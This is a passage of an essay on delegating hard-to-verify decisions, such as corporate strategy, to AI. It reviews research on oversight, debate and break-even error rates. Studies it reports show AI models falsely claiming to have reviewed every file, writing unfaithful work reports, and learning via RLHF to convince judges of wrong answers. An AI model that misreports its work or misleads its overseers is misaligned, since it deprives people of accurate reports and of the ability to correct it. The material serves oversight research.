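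Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced on tasks that were equally hard for the AIs of that time, and a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that a similar problem would persist on tasks where experts often disagree. If he is right, AIs will become more honest in work people can check, but that will be little evidence of their honesty elsewhere.

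The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* interprets the same habits as reflexes rather than attempts to earn a reward. The habits persist even when users make their dislike clear, which is odd for a system seeking approval. This reading is somewhat more hopeful, because a reflex is more likely to show up in checkable work too, where developers can notice it and train it away.

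### Counting false claims of success

Smyth and colleagues measured one form of overselling by asking 12 models to review collections of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and recording what each model read. In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 80.4 percent of these incomplete reviews, the model either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

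The AIs falsely claimed a complete review 409 times and read something from every file only 366 times. At most 47 percent of their claims of a complete review were therefore true, and that assumes they made the claim in all 366 of those runs. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and AIs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for AIs that read something from every file.

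Anyone with a record of the AI's actions could easily have checked these claims. So overselling may depend less on how hard a claim is to check than on whether anyone checked such claims during training. But the tasks were deliberately demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overselling, so the rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in everyday use.

The results also suggest that honesty training can fail to carry over to other kinds of work. After the trouble with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, but 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Nobody can say how much the training helped without comparing them to a version that skipped it, but it clearly didn't make the models honest about long and tedious work.

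Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from everyday programming sessions with records of what the AI had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of the reports. Because a good report can contain one small error, this doesn't mean that 37 percent of the work was bad.

They also built an AI checker that compares a report with the records. It scored 93 percent against the human judgments on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. A company could use a similar checker on work whose quality it can't judge. If an AI says it based a strategy on 200 customer interviews, the records can show whether it opened the interviews, though not whether it drew the right conclusion.

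### Good engineering and poor research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether skill carries over from engineering to research. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computers for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

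The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 colleagues had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents usually added caveats instead of designing a better experiment. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

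The agents were much more honest than Greenblatt's account would suggest. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and reported that their own papers fell short. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The main agent was told to double-check its helpers, and Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Greenblatt used, so it is hard to tell what explains the difference.

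Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same faults. The study is good evidence that an AI can be an excellent engineer without having good research judgment, but it can't show how common this is.

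### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Software provides larger samples, because people can review code that has already passed automated tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported an early comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38 percent of its attempts at 18 real programming tasks. METR reviewed 15 of the model's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

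Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. METR estimated that these four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the tasks usually took people. Changes that passed the tests were about as likely as the others to have poor documentation or formatting. Passing the tests therefore did little to predict the quality of the untested work, though 15 changes are too few to be sure.

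METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68 percent. METR therefore counted 68 percent as full marks, so an AI with an approval rate of 34 percent would score 50. On this scale, the AIs scored about 24 points lower with human reviewers than with automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

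The untested skills were improving too. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more of its rejected fixes had only stylistic faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on style. Reviewer approval rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the leading model of each period. The AIs also had only one attempt, while human programmers can usually revise their work after a review.

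Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They had maintainers write down what they would require before accepting a change. Programs check some of the requirements and an AI judges the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. If these are simple averages from similar settings, it scored about 87 percent on the easiest 50. A model that does good work on easier tasks can therefore still do poor work on the hardest tasks of the same kind.

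One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Opus 4.8 sent the first line of some warnings through the function and printed the other lines directly. Users would see no difference, but the lines of a warning could be separated if somebody later changed the function. Experienced programmers notice this kind of fault, which ordinary tests miss. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, so outside confirmation would be useful.

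### Evidence that skill carries over

Written grading criteria may also work for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had an AI mark each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and used the marks as the reward. A list for a question about chest pain, for instance, might require the answer to say when to call an ambulance. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, the trained model scored up to about 30 percent higher than a model rewarded using a single overall rating.

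This is encouraging because the model did better on questions with no single right answer. But an AI also marked the test against written criteria, so the result doesn't show that patients who followed the advice would be healthier. A model can learn to mention everything on a list without giving better advice. For this reason, Lu and colleagues asked their maintainers to try to get a good score with deliberately bad code, then fix the criteria.

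Developers could train research judgment in a similar way if AI reviewers could recognise good research. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. But both papers were poor, so its rejections don't show that it could tell good research from bad.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues trained models on easy questions, including school-level science, and tested them on harder ones. Training on easy questions usually produced 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that came from training on hard ones. For example, if training on hard questions raised a score from 50 to 60 percent, training on easy ones would usually raise it to between 57 and 60 percent.

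The researchers had an answer key for the hard questions, so they could score the results exactly. But the models may have learned most of the science before this training, which perhaps only taught them to use what they knew. A company deciding which country to enter can't assume that a model already knows the answer.

The results are weaker for tasks that involve preferences. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the error-prone answers of a much weaker model. GPT-4 did far better than the weaker model on standard language tasks, often approaching the level of GPT-3.5. But it gained much less when predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer, a task closer to the judgment that strategy requires.

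Skill at hard-to-check work may also improve before anyone notices. In the LessWrong test, 12 models tried to reproduce the same experiment, and the author scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Scores rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, but almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 largely succeeded. Partial progress could also have gone unnoticed in the rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. However, the author could write the requirements only because the experiment had been public since 2018, and the models may have read about it. The test shows progress on one task over time, but it doesn't show whether skill carries over from easier tasks.

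### Hiding the answer from the overseer

In all these studies, researchers could measure carry-over only because someone could eventually check the work. Kirgis and colleagues had expert graders, Smyth and colleagues had records and planted defects, and Hase and colleagues had an answer key. Nobody has anything similar for questions that are truly impossible to check.

To study how to supervise work that nobody can check, researchers usually have overseers supervise an AI on questions whose answers the researchers know but the overseers don't. If the overseers reach the right answers, the same method of supervision might also work when nobody knows the answer. Ajeya Cotra, who proposed this design in 2021, called it "sandwiching" because the AI's ability lies between the overseers' and the experts'.

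The design can reveal failures that the overseers can't see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues trained models to win the approval of human judges, who had only a few minutes to assess each answer about a long passage or a programming problem. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. Without an answer key, the higher approval would have looked like progress. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming ones.

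Debate, in which two AIs argue and a less informed judge picks the winner, has done better in some of these tests. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the source of the experiment that the 12 models had to reproduce. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two other programs took turns choosing those pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

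In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used questions about stories that the debaters could read and quote but the judges couldn't read.

| Judge | What the judge couldn't see | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small program | All but six pixels of a digit | 59% | 89% |
| AI model | The story | 48% | 76% |
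| People | The story | 60% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues found that debate cut human judges' error rate from 40 to 12 percent. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, which is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. A likely reason for the difference is that each debater in Khan's study had an opponent who could expose its mistakes.

Debate doesn't always help. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that readers became no more accurate when given short arguments for a right and a wrong answer, written by people who knew the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. In areas like mathematics, where the judges had all the information but less skill than the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting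 the judges answer alone.

Strategy often looks more like the mathematics problems. A board may have every document the AI used and still not know which market to enter, and there is no passage an honest debater could quote to settle the argument.

Good results on questions with hidden answers might not carry over to real questions if the AI can tell which ones are tests. A company could make the tests harder to spot by mixing questions it can't answer with questions it has privately answered, such as whether an unpublished product trial succeeded. If it checked the AI's responses to 60 privately answered questions and found no misleading claims, it could be about 95 percent confident that the AI makes such claims on less than 5 percent of questions of that kind. A company with hundreds of old product trials could do this easily, but one considering a merger with its largest rival would have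 few comparable cases to mix in.

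## Does delegating the most checkable decisions first still make sense?

A company that can't test an AI on mergers could still let it do the parts of a merger decision that people can check, such as valuing the rival's factories or reading its contracts. Tomašev and colleagues give the clearest version of this idea, which is to split a task until someone can verify each part. Its usefulness is limited, because some of the most important judgment may be in the part that people still can't check.

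### Splitting a task until people can check the parts

Tomašev and colleagues' rule of "contract-first decomposition" requires the delegator to decide how to verify the result before handing over a task. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part can be verified with an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. *DelegateEval* (2026), a later paper on AI agents that provide services, concludes that planning a task must include deciding how to demonstrate that it is complete.

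The rule sets a condition for each task rather than a timetable, but following it would still mean delegating checkable tasks to AI first, then others as better checks appeared.

Tomašev and colleagues would give some parts of hard-to-verify work to people, but for work like open-ended research they would use highly trusted AI systems or pay for close supervision. This is more flexible than a strict reading of the rule, which would keep AI away from anything nobody can verify.

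One proposal for subjective work is to have the AI put down a deposit before it starts. The customer would then have a fixed period to challenge the result, and a panel of experts or AI systems would settle any dispute. An error found after that period would still damage the AI's reputation.

This could work well for a logo or a market report. It would do much less for a ten-year strategy, because a 90-day dispute period would end long before anyone knew whether the strategy had worked. By the time an error appeared, the company might have replaced the AI with a newer model, so there would be no reputation left to damage.

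### What is left of a market-entry decision

The German electric bicycle maker could split its decision about Brazil like this:

| Part of the decision | How the company could check it |
|---|---|
| What import duties apply today? | Compare the answer with the official schedule |
| What would it cost to get each bicycle to a shop? | Recalculate the cost from suppliers' quotes |
| What do 500 Brazilian cyclists say they would pay? | Call back a random 30 of them |
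| Will large retailers stock the bicycles? | Score the forecasts after six months |
| Could the company survive if the whole investment failed? | Have an accountant test the figures |
| Is Brazil the best use of the money? | No good check in time |

An AI could do the first five parts under supervision. The last part depends on how those five fit together, what else the company could do with the money, and how much risk its owners want to take. Someone also has to judge whether the list leaves out anything important.

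*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Lovallo et al.) recommends a similar split for human boards. Directors score each part separately, using only the evidence about that part, and discuss the decision as a whole at the end. The article advises against combining the scores with fixed weights, partly because the criteria may interact. Suppose Brazil scores 9 out of 10 for demand and 1 for access to shops. Its average is 5, the same as for a country that scores 5 on both, but strong demand is of little use if no shop will stock the bicycles.

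Splitting the decision can still improve the judgment that remains. In 1956 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had Israeli army interviewers rate recruits on six separate traits. The average of the six ratings predicted recruits' performance better than an interviewer's general impression, and combining that average with an intuitive judgment made afterwards predicted it better still. The army could measure this because it had many recruits. Lovallo and his co-authors describe a venture capital firm that now uses the method for its investments, but they expect measuring its effect to take years.

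A task can also fail when most of its parts succeed. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports 5,250 runs in which AI models attempted long tasks made up of smaller goals. Among runs that met at least 90 percent of those goals, the share that completed the whole task fell from 95.3 percent at the smallest workload to 71.6 percent at the largest. Some of these failures were unfinished work, which a careful checker would notice. But in one setting, models handed the next step results that were correct but broke its business rules. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents' failures, similarly finds that agents often satisfy most of the constraints on a plan without producing one that works.

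Different AIs may also contradict one another. In one of the worst cases in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), one model gave a statement an 84 percent chance of being true and another gave its opposite 89 percent. Someone checking either estimate alone might find it reasonable. A program can catch this contradiction easily, since the two numbers should add up to 100 percent.

Errors in a long argument can be much harder to locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which both AI debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but would need an impractical amount of computing to find it. A 400-step case for entering Brazil could likewise be wrong even if nobody could find the faulty step.

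### A break-even error rate

A simple model shows when delegating a decision is worthwhile. Suppose the company gains V if the AI is right and loses L if the AI makes an error that nobody catches. The AI errs with probability p, a check catches a share q of its errors, and each check costs c. If people catch an error, they make the decision themselves, so there is no gain. The expected gain from delegating is

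(1 − p)V − p(1 − q)L − c

which is positive as long as

p < (V − c) ÷ (V + (1 − q)L)

A software change might gain $1,000 if it is right and lose $5,000 if it has an error that testing misses. If the tests cost $50 and catch 95 percent of errors, delegating the change is profitable on average as long as the AI is wrong less than 76 percent of the time. A strategy might gain $10 million if it is right and lose $40 million if it has an error that review misses. If the review costs $500,000 and catches only 20 percent of errors, the AI has to be wrong less than about 23 percent of the time for delegation to be profitable.

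| AI's error rate | Gain from one software change | Gain from 10,000 changes | Gain from one strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $888 | $8.9 million | $7.4 million |
| 10% | $825 | $8.3 million | $5.3 million |
| 20% | $700 | $7.0 million | $1.1 million |
| 30% | $575 | $5.8 million | −$3.1 million |
| 50% | $325 | $3.3 million | −$11.5 million |

Delegating the most checkable decisions first makes sense while the AI's error rate is still unknown, because it can be worthwhile even if the rate turns out to be higher than expected. A company that expected 10 percent errors and got 30 percent would still gain from delegating the software changes but would lose money by delegating the strategy. If it had good reason to believe the rate was 10 percent, it should delegate the strategy too.

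The software change can tolerate a higher error rate than the strategy only because its check is so good. Without checks, the highest tolerable error rate would be 17 percent for the software change and 20 percent for the strategy. The size of the decision makes no difference, since multiplying V, L and c by 1,000 leaves the limit unchanged.

All these inputs are guesses, and the ones for strategy are the least reliable. Directors might believe that a review catches 60 percent of errors when it catches 20. The model also doesn't account for checks that reject good work, as the tests in SWE-bench Verified often did. If tests rejected a fifth of the good software changes, the limit would fall from 76 to 71 percent.

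### Three ways the order could collapse

Critics who expect that delegating the most checkable decisions first won't work could mean that the early steps will yield little value, that they will provide no evidence about the later steps, or that people won't follow the order. Each claim depends on different assumptions.

The break-even model is mainly useful for estimating how much value the early steps yield. At a 10 percent error rate, one strategy is worth as much as about 6,400 software changes, so the early steps would yield little only if a company made far fewer changes than that for every strategic decision. At the software company He and colleagues studied, 12 developers would make that many changes in a year. But each change would also have to be worth $1,000 more than what people would have done, and faster coding has not always produced such a gain.

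The model takes the error rate as given, so it doesn't cover whether early steps yield evidence about that rate. They would yield none if AIs did equally well on checkable work whether they were good or bad at strategy. In the evidence so far, some skills carry over much better than others. An AI could also build a good record dishonestly, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that it could do this by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

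Evidence about the AI can be valuable even if the early tasks earn nothing. Suppose the company thinks the AI's error rate on strategy is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent. Delegating a strategy now would bring an expected gain of $1.1 million. If the company could learn the error rate first, it would delegate only if the rate was 5 percent, and its expected gain would rise to $3.7 million.

An imperfect record on checkable work can still help. If it pointed to the right rate 75 percent of the time, the expected gain would be about $2.1 million, so the record would be worth $1 million per strategy. If it was right less than about 59 percent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because the company would do best to delegate regardless of what the record showed.

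People won't delegate the most checkable decisions first if checking costs them more than it saves, or if they fear that rivals will get ahead. The model covers the first of these reasons. For the software change, testing saves more than it costs only while the AI's error rate is above about 1 percent. A company whose AI has a lower error rate would save money by dropping the tests, but it might then fail to notice if the AI got worse. Testing one change in 20 would keep most of the saving and still reveal a large change in the error rate.

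Competition could push companies to skip checks even when the checks are worthwhile for everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to give AI agents an incentive to avoid expensive safety checks, and therefore propose "safety floors", or mandatory checks for work such as handling payments or health data. Without these floors, more work could end up in what Catalini and colleagues call the Runaway Risk zone, where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

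### Why people may check too little

The model also treats the company as one decision-maker, although an employee usually does the checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, models an employee who has less at stake than her employer. She can do a task herself, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it, check the result and redo the work if she finds an error.

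When she delegates, the chance of a good result is

AI's success rate + (1 − AI's success rate) × share of errors she catches × her own success rate

In the main example, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the person delegating to it succeeds 75 percent. She would have to catch about 38 percent of the AI's errors to match her own success rate.

Huang and colleagues give the employee 8 points for a success and take away 6 for a failure, while her employer gains 14 or loses 12 and bears 30 percent of the cost of her effort. Suppose the task costs her 2 points of effort, and she is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth her time. The expected payoffs are then:

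| | Employee | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| She does the task | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| The AI does it and she doesn't check | 3.1 | 4.9 |

She delegates because that is best for her, not because she is lazy or overconfident about the AI. Her employer is worse off because it bears most of the damage from the extra errors.

A better AI can therefore make the employer worse off. If the AI succeeded 60 percent of the time, delegating would be worth 2.4 points to the employee, so she would do the task herself and her employer would get 6.9. At 65 percent, she delegates and her employer gets 4.9. A small improvement in the AI can move her from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

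Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from one clinician who examined chest X-rays. Across 38 cases, the clinician's findings fully matched those of experts 17 times without AI and 15 times with it, while the AI's own findings matched 14 times. The model implies that the clinician caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The data don't test the model, since a difference of two cases could easily be chance. The sample also excludes cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI.

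Employers can encourage checking by rewarding it when they can observe it. In the model, this makes more employees check the AI's work and fewer accept it blindly. But an employer who can observe only how long someone spends checking may pay for time rather than for errors found. HKU recommends holding reviewers accountable when missed errors surface later, as complaints or failed audits. That would work for invoices, but a bad strategy may surface only after the reviewer has left the company. Planting known errors in some documents would show the employer sooner whether reviewers catch mistakes, at least the kinds it knows how to plant.

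Huang and colleagues treat an employee's ability to spot errors as fixed, but Catalini and colleagues expect it to weaken as AI takes over routine work. That would be a drawback of starting with the most checkable tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that AI could do, especially work just beyond a junior employee's current skill. The company would be a little less efficient now but would have people who can judge harder work later.

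### Other ways to delegate a strategy

A company has options between keeping strategy for people and handing all of it to AI. The table compares five arrangements for the same strategy, using assumed rather than measured figures. Each arrangement's limit is the error rate above which it loses money.

| Arrangement | What changes | Limit | Gain at 10% errors | Gain at 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
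| The AI decides after the usual review | Nothing | 23% | $5.3 million | −$3.1 million |
| The AI advises and directors decide | They reject half of the bad advice and a third of the good | 23% | $3.5 million | −$1.8 million |
| The company tries the plan in one city first | The trial costs $2 million and exposes 70% of errors, and V falls to $9 million | 33% | $4.9 million | $0.7 million |
| The company limits the possible loss | L falls to $15 million and V to $7 million | 34% | $4.6 million | $0.8 million |
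| The AI acts at once without review | V rises to $12 million | 23% | $6.8 million | −$3.6 million |

Letting the AI advise may be the safest choice if the directors can tell good advice from bad, which many of the Kenyan business owners apparently couldn't. If the directors rejected only a tenth of the good advice, the limit would rise to 29 percent.

A reversible trial helps because it exposes errors while the company can still withdraw. The bicycle maker could sell in São Paulo for a year before building a national network. This wouldn't work for a merger, which is very hard to undo. A trial can also mislead if rivals respond only to a national launch. Tomašev and colleagues also use reversibility to determine what happens when an AI fails. They would let a system reassign reversible work automatically, but require it to stop or call a person when the failure is critical and irreversible.

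Companies can limit losses even when they can't check an AI's decisions. Tomašev and colleagues describe digital spending mandates that cap how much an AI can spend. They would give new or untrusted systems low limits and close oversight, then relax both as a system's reputation improved. But a spending limit covers only money, so an AI that stays within it could still reveal the company's plans to a rival or anger a regulator.

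A track record gives the company a better idea of the AI's error rate but, unlike the other arrangements, leaves the limit unchanged. It therefore works well with a trial or a spending limit, either of which lets the company gather relevant evidence at a lower cost than a full strategy would.

Acting at once without review has the highest expected gain if the AI makes few errors, which is why early full deference can look attractive. But it also loses the most if the AI makes many errors. The table's assumption that an error costs at most $40 million favors this arrangement. If one uncaught error in 100 cost the company $2 billion more, the average loss per error would rise to $60 million and the limit would fall from 23 to 17 percent. Under the full deference that Greenblatt describes, the loss could be permanent, because people might never regain control.

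### The cost of waiting

A company that leaves strategy to people while it tests an AI may miss out on gains from delegating sooner. Suppose it makes one strategic decision a year for ten years and again thinks the AI's error rate is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent. Delegating all ten decisions from the start would bring an expected $11 million. If checkable work would eventually reveal the AI's true error rate on strategy, it would be worth waiting up to seven years to find out.

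If the company were already 90 percent confident in the lower error rate, delegating from the start would bring in about $61 million, and it would be worth waiting at most about nine months. If work on checkable tasks revealed nothing about performance on strategy, each year of waiting would cost money and bring no benefit.

These figures assume that the AI stays the same for ten years. The company might replace it within a year. The old model's record would then be less useful, but the newer model might make fewer errors, which would be a separate reason to wait.

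Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks a similar question about the most extreme case, launching superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He compares the launch to a dangerous operation for a fatal disease. Surgeons may improve if the patient waits, but the patient could die first. About 170,000 people die each day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths.

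In his simplest example, people have an average of 40 years left to live, but would have 1,400 if the launch succeeded. Launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below

1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97 percent

When Bostrom allows for progress in safety, waiting often becomes better, though usually for no more than a few years. The best wait is longest when progress is at an intermediate speed, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting gains little if it is very slow. In many of the cases he considers, he favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

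Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. His simple calculation would also justify killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, a conclusion few would accept. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even someone who accepts Bostrom's figures should count only the delays that checking causes. If better decisions could prevent one in 1,000 of those 170,000 daily deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 62,000 more deaths. But delegating the most checkable decisions first would delay an AI that set a country's health policy, not one that designed drugs for people to test in trials. A government could shorten the delay by trying the health policy in a few regions first.
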